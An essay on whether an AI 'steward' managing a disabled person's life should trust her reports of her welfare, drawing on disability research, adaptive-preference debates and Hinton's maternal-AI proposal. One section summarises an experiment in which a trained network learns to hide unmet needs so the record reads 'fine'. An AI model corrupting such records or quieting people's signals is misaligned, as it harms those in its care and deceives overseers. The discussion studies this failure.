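# Deference to self-reported welfare in AI stewardship of humans

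## What it would mean for an AI steward to take people's word about their welfare

Deference to self-reported welfare means treating what people say about how well their lives are going as authoritative. Disabled people have long demanded it of doctors and officials. The same demand arises for AI systems if they come to make decisions for people much less capable than themselves, because they will need some way to tell whether the people in their care are doing well. The obvious way is to ask, but it is much less clear how far the systems should trust the answers.

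In an invented case, Ruth is 61 and, since a stroke, cannot walk far or manage money. An AI system pays her bills, orders her food and medicine, hires her carers and keeps her diary. Every Sunday it asks her how things are, and she says she is content. But the system also has a statistical model of her, based on her sleep, appetite, phone calls and the records of many people in similar circumstances, which gives an 80 per cent chance that she is doing badly. She has stopped ringing her sister and spends most afternoons alone at the window. The system could end those afternoons alone by booking a driver and a place at a day centre, but Ruth has not asked it to.

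A system in this position is a steward, meaning an agent that makes decisions for people who depend on it and cannot fully check its judgement. The inability to check matters as much as the dependence. Ruth would also depend on an accountant, but she could pay a second one to check the books, whereas she has nobody who can check the 80 per cent.

Ruth gives the steward a welfare report on Sundays, a statement about how well her life is going. Such a report is easily confused with a preference, a choice or consent. Ruth has a preference if she would rather live nearer her sister, she makes a choice when she picks one carer over another, and she gives consent when she lets that carer wash her. None of these is a sure guide to her welfare. People consent to dental work that they dread, and they choose to give away money they could have used. Ruth can be content where she is and still prefer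 to move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) includes a point from the sociologist Tom Shakespeare that a disabled person who says life is good may be telling the listener to keep their pity to themselves. Ruth might likewise say "I'm content" to ask the steward to leave her alone. She would then be expressing a preference, which the steward might have good reason to respect without learning much about how she is.

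### Three strengths of deference

Under evidential deference, the steward weighs Ruth's answer with the other evidence about her welfare. Suppose, for illustration, that people who are doing well tell a steward they are content nine times in ten, and people who are doing badly say so four times in ten. Before Sunday, the odds that Ruth is doing badly are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Her answer that she is content multiplies those odds by 0.4/0.9, which leaves about 1.8 to 1, or 64 per cent. If only one in ten people who are doing badly would say they were content, the same answer would lower the probability to 31 per cent. If nine in ten would, the answer would carry no information and the probability would stay at 80 per cent.

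How much the steward should trust someone who says they are fine depends almost entirely on how often people in trouble say the same. The steward must also avoid counting the same evidence twice, since a model that has learned from Ruth's earlier Sundays already reflects her contentment. Whether a 64 per cent probability justifies the day centre depends on how bad it would be to make Ruth go if she is content, compared with leaving her at the window if she is unhappy.

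Under presumptive deference, by contrast, the steward accepts the report unless it has counter-evidence of a kind specified beforehand, such as an untreated infection, a carer who stands in the room while Ruth answers, or a quite different answer that she gave her sister. The steward's general estimate is not on the list, and would not be even at 95 per cent. Ruth's afternoons therefore stay as they are for now, but the steward has good reason to check for the kinds of evidence that are on the list, by asking her again when the carer has gone home or by calling the doctor. The approach is vulnerable to how the list is drafted, because if a conflict with the steward's own estimate counts as counter-evidence, the steward is no longer presuming the report is right and is back to weighing it against that estimate.

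Under final deference, Ruth's report settles what the steward does. It may tell her about the day centre and that her sister has not heard from her, but if she repeats that she is content, the steward changes nothing, whatever it concludes from its model. This protects her completely against a steward with a bad theory of what is good for her, but it also leaves her where she is if a carer has frightened her into the answer. A report of contentment at least suggests leaving things alone. If Ruth said she was miserable, the steward would have to turn to her preferences or its own judgement to find out what to change, so a steward that defers finally on how she is doing may still have a great deal to decide.

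### What a report is evidence of

How much authority a person's report of their welfare deserves depends partly on what welfare is. By "well-being", psychologists usually mean a state of mind, such as satisfaction with life, which people can report more or less directly. Philosophers usually mean how well a life is going for the person living it, and they disagree about what that consists of.

On hedonism, positive experiences make a life go better, negative experiences make it go worse, and nothing else ultimately counts. If Ruth enjoys her afternoons, they are good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives self-reports considerable weight on this view, provided that people tend to be well placed to assess the quality of their own experience. This condition is easier to accept for reports about the present moment than for reports about a longer period. It is hard to see who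 could correct Ruth about how this minute feels, but when she sums up her week on Sunday, she relies partly on memory.

Desire-fulfilment theory says that a person's welfare consists in getting what she wants, or what she would want under idealised conditions, such as having fuller information. Her reports are still substantial evidence, but they can now be wrong in two ways. People do not always know their own desires, and they know even less about whether those desires have been or will be fulfilled. Suppose Ruth wants her sister to be well, but the sister is ill and has told nobody in the family. Ruth is sincerely content, yet one of her strongest desires is unfulfilled, and a steward that handles the hospital correspondence knows more about that than she does. On the idealised version, her reports are even weaker evidence, because she too has to guess what she would want if she knew what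 the day centre was like.

On an objective-list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Philosophers commonly list happiness, achievement, knowledge, deep personal relationships, autonomy, aesthetic experience and virtue. Contentment bears only on happiness, so a steward could believe all of Ruth's report and still conclude that she has too little friendship. The philosopher Daniel Brock similarly argues that disabled people may flourish in the subjective parts of well-being while serious disabilities keep them from valuable activities and limit their self-determination. Campbell, Nyholm and Walter reply that prominent forms of impairment are compatible in principle with achievement, happiness, knowledge and rewarding relationships.

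A steward that judges welfare by an objective list still needs to listen, because lists can be wrong and the people they misdescribe are often the first to notice. Martha Nussbaum's early list of the capabilities a flourishing life requires included the exercise of the five senses, which ruled out anyone blind or deaf. From about 2000 she worded her capabilities more broadly, and this one became the ability to use the senses, imagine, think and reason. Much of what disabled people tell others about their lives also has little to do with feelings. The encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and could swallow only puréed food, and who ran a psychotherapy practice, travelled, made art by mouth and took her blender out to dinner with friends. Her testimony describes achievements and friendships that an outsider with a checklist might never have guessed. The steward could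 likewise ask Ruth what she does at the window. If she has kept a count of the birds in that garden for thirty years, its sensors have recorded as inactivity something that gave her knowledge and pleasure.

None of these theories makes a report true just because it is sincere. Even under hedonism, the theory most favourable to self-reports, the reason to believe Ruth is that she is well placed to know, and that is a matter of degree. Anyone who wants final deference therefore has to justify it by something other than the accuracy of the reports.

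### Best judge and right to decide

Ruth's right to decide is a ground for deferring to her, because people can have authority even over matters on which they are mistaken. This differs from the claim that she is the best judge of her own welfare, which is about knowledge and means that she is more likely than the steward to be right.

Evidence about how well people judge their own welfare bears on the first claim but not on the second, their right to decide. In surveys, many people with serious disabilities rate their lives far higher than outsiders expect. This result, known as the disability paradox, supports the first claim. Sceptics dispute that claim by suggesting that such contentment is an adaptive preference, one that people form because their options are few. If Ruth turned out to play down her pain habitually, the steward should believe her less about pain, but she would have just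 as much right to decide how to spend her afternoons. The steward could tell her it thinks she is unhappy and still not book the driver.

The claims also cover different people. A small child may be the best available witness to her own stomach ache but have no right to refuse the medicine, while a competent adult may have the right to refuse it even if she is wrong about what it would do for her. The right to decide covers only decisions, so it gives the steward no reason to record "content" as a fact. A steward that confused the two grounds for deference might override Ruth once it found she had made an error, or might keep treating a false report as true out of obedience to her.

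The disability rights movement has relied on both. Charlton (1998), in *Nothing About Us Without Us*, wrote that politically active disabled people were beginning to proclaim that they know what is best for themselves and their community. He also read the slogan in his title as a demand for self-determination. He first heard it in South Africa in 1993 from Michael Masutha and William Rowland, two leaders of Disabled People South Africa, who had picked it up from an Eastern European speaker at an international disability rights conference. CCRW's *Understanding Nothing About Us Without Us* traces the slogan further back, to the Polish *Nic o nas bez nas* and the principle behind Poland's *Nihil novi* constitution, that people affected by a decision should take part in making it.

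It began as a rule about who takes part in decisions. The Zimbabwean activist Joshua Malinga told Charlton a similar story about representation. At a Rehabilitation International conference in Winnipeg, some 200 of the 5,000 delegates were disabled. They asked for half the seats on the executive committee, lost the vote heavily, and with some others founded Disabled Peoples' International. Charlton did not think that disabled people were always right about their own lives. He set out to explain why so many acquiesce in oppression, and he wrote that activists had replaced a "false consciousness" of self-pity and helplessness with dignity and anger. On his account, a person may think her situation is worse or better than it is, but she should still have control.

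The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2018) has since written the demand into its reading of the disability convention. Its *General comment No. 7* ties the motto to meaningful participation. Consultation must begin early and come before a law or policy is approved. Public authorities should give priority to the views of disabled people's organisations on matters that directly concern them, and must afterwards explain clearly how they considered those views and why they decided as they did. A duty to explain would have little point if the views always prevailed. The committee is writing about governments and representative organisations, so applying its guidance to one woman and her steward is an analogy, but a useful one. The steward would have to hear from Ruth before deciding anything about her afternoons, tell her what its model shows, and give her its reasons afterwards.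 It could do all this while doubting that she is content. It would fail the demand if it took her Sunday answer at face value but rearranged her week around it without discussing the changes with her.

### The mother and the baby

The best-known proposal for how powerful AI systems should treat weaker people starts from a much less equal relationship, that of a mother and her baby. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made it in August 2025 at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his argument that capable AI systems will seek to survive and gain control, that people will fail to dominate them, and that developers should therefore give them "maternal instincts". Hinton said the only model he knew of a more intelligent being controlled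 by a less intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby".

He has repeated the idea through 2026. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that one of his slides in Toronto had the AI mothers wanting people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". These two aims may conflict, since happiness is the hedonist's aim and realizing one's potential sounds more like an entry on an objective list. He returned to the comparison in October at the Starmus festival in Tenerife and in a lecture in Vienna. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) pointed out that nobody has shown how to build such a disposition reliably.

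A baby controls its mother by crying, smiling and going quiet, though it cannot outvote, outwit or replace her. Hinton, quoted in Boran (2026), says that you can fire an assistant but not your mother. Boran objects that people need governance and accountability from AI. If Ruth could dismiss her steward, one that misread her would eventually lose its place. Without that power, her only control is through her signals, including her reports of how she is doing. That control fails if she does not send signals when things go wrong, or if the steward finds a way to quiet them without fixing what caused them.

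Taken literally, the comparison also supports only the weakest kind of deference. A mother treats her baby's cry as evidence, but she still has the baby vaccinated when it protests, and nobody thinks she has wronged it. Unlike the baby, Ruth has language and a right to decide. Charlton complained that others had kept disabled people in paternalistic dependency, so the disability rights movement is unlikely to want a mother's care for her baby as its model.

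*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, preprint, November 2026) is the only attempt so far to put Hinton's picture into mathematics, and it avoids relying on people's reports where it can. In its toy world, people get thirsty and ask for water, and a neural network has two steps to bring it. The water may be poisoned, and the network also earns reward from a separate task. Each outcome has a fixed grade, based on what happens to the thirsty person rather than on any report of it: 1 if no harm occurs, 0.2 if a request goes unserved past its deadline, and 0 if anyone receives poisoned water. For each action, the network learns to estimate the worst grade that could result even if it acted as well as possible afterwards. A veto rules out every action that scores below one half, as long as some action scores higher.

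Two of Balogh's results show why. In the first, he mixes into the training signal a voice that always says everything is fine. If that voice has weight *f*, the network's estimate for a missed request settles at (1 − *f*) × 0.2 + *f* × 1, which reaches the veto's threshold of 0.5 when *f* is 0.375. For poisoned water, *f* has to reach 0.5. Any voice that always gives the same reassuring answer would have this effect, even without malice. If Ruth always said she was fine, a steward that weighed her answers by the odds, as in the earlier arithmetic, would learn to ignore them. A steward that gave her word a fixed share of its estimate would drift towards "fine" however she was.

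For the second result, Balogh gives the trained networks a new action, hiding, which earns a high reward, leaves the thirsty person waiting and makes the record read "fine". A network that learned to measure harm from the record chose hiding at nearly every step. It caused real harm of 0.264 per step, twenty-two times the unavoidable level of 0.012, while its reported harm was zero. A network that learned from the person's actual state caused only the unavoidable harm. The experiment doesn't address the larger problem of how a steward might shape what people themselves say, because the network corrupts only a record.

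The remedy is easy to apply in a world where the experimenter can read thirst as a variable. Ruth's contentment can't be read that way. Her sleep and her phone calls are only further signs of it, and someone has to decide what they indicate, just as Balogh had to write the list of harms before any learning began. Balogh also says that his remedy would fail if the network could fake the relief itself. The observed state would then be false, and the recipient's own signal, the token of thanks, would have to serve as the evidence.

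## Surveys and accuracy tests of people's own ratings of their lives

For about fifty years, researchers have asked ill and disabled people to rate their lives, and have asked healthy people, relatives or hospital staff to guess what such lives are like. The guesses are usually lower than the self-ratings. A steward that doubted Ruth's report that she is "content" because a life like hers looks bleak would be making a very common judgement. The gap doesn't show which side is right, so some researchers have tested the self-ratings by recording moods through the day, asking former patients to look back, and varying the circumstances in which people answer.

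### Serious disability and locked-in syndrome

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people about their quality of life. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent called it good or excellent. People who rated their lives well and people who rated them badly both explained their ratings by how far they had found a balance between body, mind and spirit and kept up harmonious relationships with those around them. Such interviews leave out anyone who could not or would not sit through one, probably including some of the people who are worst off.

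According to the *International Encyclopaedia of Ethics* entry on disability and well-being, Albrecht and Devlieger compared their figure with the 80 to 85 per cent of people without disabilities who say they are satisfied or very satisfied with their lives. The gap of 25 to 30 points is only rough, because the two questions differ, but it tends to be overlooked when the finding is called a "paradox". Disabled people rate their lives higher than others expect, but lower than people without disabilities rate their own. The same entry cites an older example of the higher ratings, a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance in which dialysis patients put their quality of life at 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the general population put the patients' quality of life at 0.32.

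Medical experience doesn't seem to correct the error. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999), a fact sheet that the campaign group Not Dead Yet compiled with Gill's help, cites a 1994 study of people paralysed by injuries high in the spinal cord. Of these, 86 per cent rated their quality of life as average or better, but only 17 per cent of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought they would say the same after such an injury. The two groups were answering different questions, since the staff were making a forecast and the patients were describing their current lives. Emergency staff also see people in the first hours after an injury and rarely years later.

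People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but paralysed in all four limbs and unable to speak, usually after a stroke in the brainstem. In the classic form, they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of the French association for the condition, asking them to rate their present life from −5 (the worst period they had ever had) to +5 (the best period of their life before the syndrome). Of the 65 people whose answers they could use, 47 (72 per cent) rated themselves at 0 or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4. Few people were in the middle, so a single average for the whole group would be misleading.

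The result depends a good deal on the people missing from the final sample of 65. Seventy-seven people did not reply, and Bruno and colleagues excluded another 26 for incomplete answers. Those 26 had less education and more pain than the final sample. The happy share was 72 per cent of the sample, but it would be 28 per cent of everyone invited if all the missing people were unhappy, and 89 per cent if they were all happy. Neither extreme is likely, but Bruno and colleagues thought that most of the biases pushed the ratings up. All the participants belonged to a patients' association, and they had been locked in for a median of eight years. About half had regained some speech and 70 per cent some movement in a limb, so many no longer had the near-total paralysis and loss of speech that the term "locked-in" suggests.

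Only half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. Among the unhappy, 14 per cent did. Bruno and colleagues admit that the happy group's answers complicate their statement of happiness. The two need not conflict, because a person may be content with life as it is and still dread the condition another emergency would leave them in. Four of the 59 people who answered the question about euthanasia wished for it.

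People who had been locked in for longer were happier. This may mean that they had adapted, but the unhappy may also have died sooner. Following the same people over time helps to separate the two explanations. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) reports a six-year follow-up. According to a summary in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, the researchers surveyed 39 people in 2007 and again in 2013, and nearly 75 per cent reported a quality of life that was stable or better. The degree of physical handicap in 2007 did not correlate with quality of life in 2013. The follow-up could include only people who lived to 2013 and answered again, so it shows that contentment often lasts among survivors but not how many unhappy people had died or stopped responding.

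Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) reviewed the literature in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* and noted that patients' quality of life is better than caregivers and relatives tend to assume. But outsiders can also miss suffering. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 respondents were in pain, and most of these had not told clinical staff. A nurse might therefore think such a patient's life is much worse than the patient does, while also not knowing that he is in pain.

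### How much lower disabled people rate their lives

These surveys do not support the claim, made by some writers, that disability makes almost no difference to how people rate their lives. Literary Hub's *Why Disability Isn't—Or Shouldn't Be—An Obstacle to Happiness* states that people with physical disabilities do not rate their well-being significantly lower than others do, and quotes a literature survey that refers to a "massive body of research". Hiller's *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (2023) traced the quotation to a 2007 article in which the legal scholars Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger argued that courts should not award accident victims damages for lost enjoyment of life. The article cited three papers for the quoted sentence: a polemic against assisted-suicide laws, a paper that covered only spinal cord injury, and a large 1990 survey by Mehnert and colleagues in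 which disabled people were more than four times as likely as others to say they were dissatisfied with their lives.

Hiller found a similar problem with the most famous study in the field, published by Brickman and colleagues in 1978. Its 29 participants with spinal cord injuries rated their happiness about a year after the accident at 2.96 out of 5. This was above the scale's midpoint of 2.5 but far below the 4.41 they gave, looking back, for their happiness before the accident. Yet many people believe the study showed that accident victims return to their old level of happiness within a couple of years.

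No systematic review of disability in general existed, so Hiller did his own search. He checked the first 1,000 results for each of three phrases in two databases, and every issue of the journal *Rehabilitation Psychology* since 2000. He kept studies from Western countries that compared disabled with non-disabled people and were not limited to one condition. Ten papers qualified. He had set these criteria beforehand, but he weighed the results by judgement rather than pooling them statistically.

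The most informative of the ten studies follow the same people from before they became disabled. Lucas used yearly surveys of German and British households, in which people rate their satisfaction with life. Satisfaction fell very little among people who acquired a mild disability. It fell a good deal among those with moderate or severe disabilities, and showed no sign of recovering over the roughly five years he followed them. After he allowed for changes in income and employment, their satisfaction was still half a standard deviation below where it had started. Oswald and Powdthavee found somewhat more recovery in the same surveys, though people with severe disabilities did not recover fully. In Australia, Jones and colleagues also found a sharp drop at onset that did not reverse.

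Pagán-Rodríguez found the opposite in the same German data. Five years after onset, the men in his sample did not differ significantly from how they were three years before it. Hiller discounts this finding for good reasons. Pagán-Rodríguez counted people as disabled if they reported poor health two years running, a criterion that accounted for 63 per cent of his sample in one of the two papers, and he did not require them to be disabled in later years. Someone who recovered from a bad illness would therefore look like someone who had adapted to a disability.

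Hiller also concludes that disabled people in wealthy countries typically lead good lives. Some of the averages he cites are modest. People who had been seriously disabled for four years or more rated their lives at 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4. The average in Pagán-Rodríguez's study was 5.50, exactly the midpoint of a scale that Hiller gives as 1 to 10. These averages rule out general misery, but alone they are weak support for calling the lives good. Mehnert's survey gives better support, since more than two-thirds of its disabled respondents were satisfied. The satisfied share fell with severity, from 86 per cent among people with slight disabilities to 80 per cent for moderate ones, 61 per cent for somewhat severe ones and 49 per cent for very severe ones.

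Part of the difference comes from the social conditions disabled people live in. Emerson and colleagues found that differences in these conditions accounted for 73 per cent of the gap in well-being among working-age adults in the UK. In a study of young Australians, they accounted for 74 per cent of the gap on one measure of mental health and 54 per cent on another. A survey of 21 European countries by van Campen and van Santvoort found a gap in every country, with the smallest, about half a standard deviation, in Finland. Vitality was the factor that explained most of the gap, ahead of work and social contacts. Their definition of disability included people whose daily activities were hampered by illness, so low vitality is unsurprising. Such statistics also can't separate a job that an employer refused to adapt from one that nobody could have adapted. Hiller gives the example of his chronic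 migraine, which has kept him from social events that no accommodation would have let him attend. The distinction matters in practice to a steward, which can do something about a missing ramp or a lack of social plans.

Hiller lists 20 results for single conditions and judges that 14 count against the view that disability makes no difference in itself, four count in favour and two are unclear. Ratings are lower after spinal cord and brain injuries and with Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease, migraine and rheumatoid arthritis. But in the studies he lists, adults with spina bifida or cerebral palsy rate their lives about as highly as other people do, although children with cerebral palsy do not. People have these two disabilities from birth or soon after, and Hiller suggests that adults have built their identities and preferences around them.

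*How Disability Affects Well-Being* (Blog of the APA, 2025), a summary of the review, illustrates the variety by saying that people with spinal cord injuries have, on average, a substantially lower quality of life than people with schizophrenia. That comparison deserves some caution because it draws on separate bodies of research, and the schizophrenia entry in Hiller's list reports a good overall quality of life without comparing it to that of people who don't have the condition. The broader pattern doesn't depend on this comparison. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, whose empirical claims about disability and well-being Hiller was criticising, is more sceptical than he is that the studies converge, because their methods differ. Hiller reports, however, that he and Barnes agree on more than they dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts his review as a corrective to the claim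 of no difference and adds that it is compatible with outcomes that vary widely from person to person.

Ruth became disabled in her fifties or later. Given the review, the steward should not be surprised that she is content or assume that she must be content just because people adapt.

### Relatives' ratings in dementia

Dementia makes it harder to choose between self-ratings and outsiders' ratings, because it can damage the memory and judgement that self-ratings rely on. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) pooled 96 studies that compared people's ratings of their own quality of life with proxy ratings by relatives or care staff. The most common questionnaire asks about 13 things, including mood, memory, family, money and life as a whole, and offers four answers from poor to excellent.

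People with dementia rated their lives higher than their proxies did. The gap was about half a standard deviation when proxies gave their own opinion of the person's life, and about a quarter of a standard deviation when they answered as they thought the person would. It seems that proxies often know the person would give a higher rating, but disagree with it. However, only a tenth of the comparisons asked proxies to answer as the person would, and these came largely from different studies than the rest, so other differences between the studies may partly explain the contrast.

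Neither the self-rating nor the proxy's rating is obviously right. A daughter's exhaustion may affect how she rates her father's life, and he may not notice how much she now does for him. The pooled results also leave out people whose dementia was too advanced for them to fill in a questionnaire, so they provide little evidence about the stage at which families and doctors rely on proxies most.

Predicting how a person would rate her life is different from judging how well it is going. If a steward's developers asked carers "How is she?", the carers would give their own judgements, which would include their views about dementia. Asking "What would she say?" instead would produce predictions that the developers could check against the person's own answers for as long as she can give them.

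### Moods through the day and memories of illness

Researchers can test a person's summary of their life by comparing it with how that person feels from hour to hour. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 matched healthy people. For a week, the devices prompted them at unpredictable times each day to record their current mood. The moods recorded by the two groups did not differ reliably. Healthy people who imagined life on dialysis predicted much worse moods than the patients recorded. The patients estimated and recalled their own moods quite accurately, whereas the healthy participants rated theirs as worse than they had been.

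This is strong evidence against the suspicion that patients feign good moods on a weekly questionnaire and are miserable the rest of the time. It is weaker evidence that dialysis makes no difference to mood. If the two groups are treated as independent samples, a study of this size would miss a true gap of half a standard deviation, the loss that Lucas found, about three times in ten. The sample also omits patients who were too ill or tired to respond to prompts from a device several times a day. And a momentary rating is still a self-report. The person doesn't have to remember and sum up past moods, but still decides what counts as a pleasant one.

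Former patients can compare life with and without a condition from experience, but they may rate life with it differently than current patients do. *Misremembering Colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) compared people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. Both groups gave utility ratings, which express how good or bad a state of health is by what a person would give up to be free of it. The former patients valued life with a colostomy less than the current patients did.

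The former patients may have misremembered, as the title suggests, or the current ones may have talked themselves into thinking life with the bag was not so bad. The two groups may also have had different experiences, since someone who expects the bag to go within months has less reason to get used to it. A later study of kidney transplants by Smith and several of the same colleagues addressed that last possibility by questioning the same people before and after the operation. Patients expected the transplant to improve their lives more than it did. Afterwards, they remembered their earlier quality of life as worse than they had rated it at the time.

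People's later judgments of an illness are therefore not a neutral check on what they said while they were ill. The *International Encyclopaedia of Ethics* entry attributes the error to a focusing illusion. Someone who imagines life without an arm thinks about the arm and overlooks the books, conversations and walks that would stay much the same. People who once had a disability know the facts about it, but they can still dwell on them. If the steward found a way to improve Ruth's mobility and she later said the years before had been awful, the steward should be slow to conclude that her old Sunday answers were false.

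### Question order and passing mood

Several experiments in the 1980s suggested that people form their judgments of life satisfaction on the spot, from whatever is on their minds. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and Communication*, asked students how often they went on dates and how happy they were with life. The answers were almost unrelated when the question about life came first (a correlation of −0.12), but the correlation was 0.66 when the question about dating came first. Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. People reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but the difference disappeared if the interviewer first mentioned the weather, apparently because they then discounted its effect on their mood.

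These effects have held up poorly. If they were typical, a steward could learn very little from one Sunday answer, but Schimmack and Oishi (2005) pooled studies of question order and found that its effects were usually small. *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?* (Lucas and Lawless, 2013) matched the answers of more than a million Americans to the weather where they lived and found no reliable connection. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine experiments that put people into good or bad moods and found that mood had small and inconsistent effects on their life satisfaction.

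Some surveys still show large order effects. The economist Angus Deaton (2012), in *The Financial Crisis and the Well-Being of Americans*, found that people rated their lives lower when an interviewer had just asked them about politics, and that the drop was far larger than the effect of the crisis at its worst. Even averages over thousands of people can therefore change for reasons unrelated to their lives. A steward comparing Ruth's answers over a year would do well to ask in the same words, at the same point in the conversation, and not straight after telling her about a gas bill. It could also ask more often, since random disturbances tend to cancel out over many Sundays, although this would not remove the effect of something that recurs every Sunday, such as the presence of the same carer.

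### Response shift

Even when passing moods don't affect how people rate their lives, the same score may mean different things at different times because their standard has changed. Researchers call this change in standard "response shift". The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014) quotes Tom Shakespeare on one way it can happen. He says people who cope with a disability gradually redefine what they expect of themselves, so someone who once needed a ten-mile ramble to be content decides that a half-mile stroll is fine.

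Suppose a man rates his walking by dividing the distance he can walk by the distance he considers ideal, then multiplying by 10. Before his illness, he can walk seven miles and his ideal is ten, so he gives himself a 7. Afterwards, he can walk 0.35 miles and his ideal is half a mile, so he gives himself a 7 again, although he can walk only one-twentieth as far.

A researcher who suspects that the man's standard has shifted can ask him to rescore his old walks by the standard he uses now. Seven miles is far beyond the half mile at the top of his present scale, so the old walks score 10 and the researcher records a fall from 10 to 7. If the man had instead scored his present walks by his old standard, the fall would have been from 7 to 0.35. The size of the fall therefore depends on which standard the researcher holds fixed. The correction also relies on the man's memory of his old walks, and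 the transplant patients show how such memories can go wrong.

The arithmetic doesn't show that he has made a mistake, either. If he enjoys the 600 yards as much as he once enjoyed the seven miles, a hedonist would say that 7 is the right score both times. Someone who thinks that vigorous activity is good in itself would say he has lost something he no longer notices.

Bruno and colleagues chose their scale to limit this problem. Each person compared the present with the best and worst periods of their own life, so they had less reason to compare themselves with other patients or to answer "well, under the circumstances". But both ends of the scale may be distorted. People with paraplegia may remember their past as happier than other people remember theirs, and if locked-in patients do the same, the top of the scale is too high and their ratings of the present are too low. For some people,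 the first months of being locked in were presumably the worst they had ever known. If so, the illness itself lowered the point they call −5, which would make any later period look better.

Response shift also affects Hiller's comparisons. If disabled people rate their lives by a more modest standard than their neighbours do, the measured gap understates what they have lost by the neighbours' standard. Surveys that follow people over time, however, give a reason not to overstate this effect. If people quickly lowered their standards to fit their new circumstances, their ratings should recover, but in Lucas's data the ratings of people with moderate and severe disabilities stayed down for years.

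### What a steward could learn from these ratings

Outsiders' errors in these studies mostly run in the same direction, so a steward trained on outsiders' ratings would learn the same bias. If healthy members of the public scored its training examples, it would learn to rate a dialysis patient's welfare at about 0.32, although the patients rate their own at 0.52. More examples of the same kind would make it more confident in 0.32. The 80 per cent chance that Ruth is doing badly could be biased in the same way, because somebody had to decide which people in the model's records counted as doing badly. If clinicians decided this from case notes, the figure may partly reflect how clinicians feel about strokes.

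A steward would do better to learn from the reports of people who live with the condition than to add 0.2 to every estimate, because the gap varies with the condition and with the question the outsider answers. Averages also hide people like the 18 in the French survey with a median of −4, and a general upward correction would make them harder to find. The steward would also do well to keep looking for particular problems people may not have mentioned, such as pain.

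For presumptive deference, the evidence helps to decide what should count as evidence against a person's self-report. An outsider's feeling that he could not bear to live like that should not count, however much medical training he has. Evidential deference requires knowing how often people who are doing badly say they are content, which these studies do not measure. To measure it, researchers would need a way to identify people who are doing badly without asking them. Riis and colleagues came closest, but they compared one kind of self-report with another.

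In all of these studies, the researchers had no power over the lives they asked about and nothing to gain from a high score. The French survey is the nearest to an exception, because its participants needed a caregiver's help to communicate their answers. Bruno and colleagues had asked in writing that helpers not influence the responses, but they acknowledged that dependence on the helper and a wish to give acceptable answers may have biased some of them. A steward that collected people's ratings each Sunday would also run their households for the rest of the week.

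## The dispute over contentment that comes from adapting to poor conditions

Suppose the steward has ruled out the errors that surveys can detect. Ruth's answer is sincere, it doesn't depend on her mood or on who is in the room, and she feels much as she says she does. A sceptic can still object that she is content only because she has stopped wanting anything she can't have from her armchair. If so, the steward can conclude from her contentment only that she has few unmet wishes, not that her life is going well. This is the oldest objection to taking people's word about their welfare, and philosophers have given it two quite different forms.

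### The fox's grapes and the Bengal widows

The political theorist Jon Elster took his version from a fable. A fox wants some grapes, finds he can't reach them, and decides they are sour and he never wanted them. Elster objects to how the fox came by his new preference. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), the philosopher Jessica Begon compares accounts of this kind. Elster's requires that the change happened unconsciously, while Colburn's requires that it could only have happened unconsciously. Bovens's requires that the new preference clashes with the fox's other beliefs, such as his views on how sweet fruit should be. A fox who admitted the grapes were out of reach and deliberately cultivated a taste for sweeter fruit lower down would have adapted without fooling himself.

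To apply this test, the steward would need to know how Ruth came to be content. She may have thought hard, in the months after her stroke, about what she could still enjoy, and chosen the garden. Or she may have found the bus to her sister's house too difficult and then come to think that her sister had always been dull company.

Martha Nussbaum thinks that Elster's test is wrong to judge a preference by how it formed rather than by its content. Most adults who hoped as children to become great opera singers gave up that hope without ever deciding to, and nobody distrusts their later career preferences for that reason. Careful reflection does not make a preference sound, either. Educational videos from SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women, made women more aware of their options. Nussbaum argues that we regard the resulting change in their preferences as progress because we already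 think self-respect and economic agency are good. If the videos had persuaded the women that they were made for physical abuse, nobody would call that progress, however well informed the women were. On her account, a preference is adaptive when a person with few options has come to prefer something that she should not prefer.

Amartya Sen's best-known example comes from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness than widowers, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. Given equal numbers of each, an official who allocated medical care based on those answers would have found about 19 widowers in need for every widow. Sen argues that the women were satisfied with less because they had a subordinate place in the family and were used to much less food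 and worse health.

The example is persuasive because the widows were asked about their health, which people can be plainly wrong about, and someone could check for malnutrition without asking them. It shows that deprived people may fail to report a harm that others can measure, but not that they are wrong about how happy they are. The steward's Sunday question is closer to a question about happiness.

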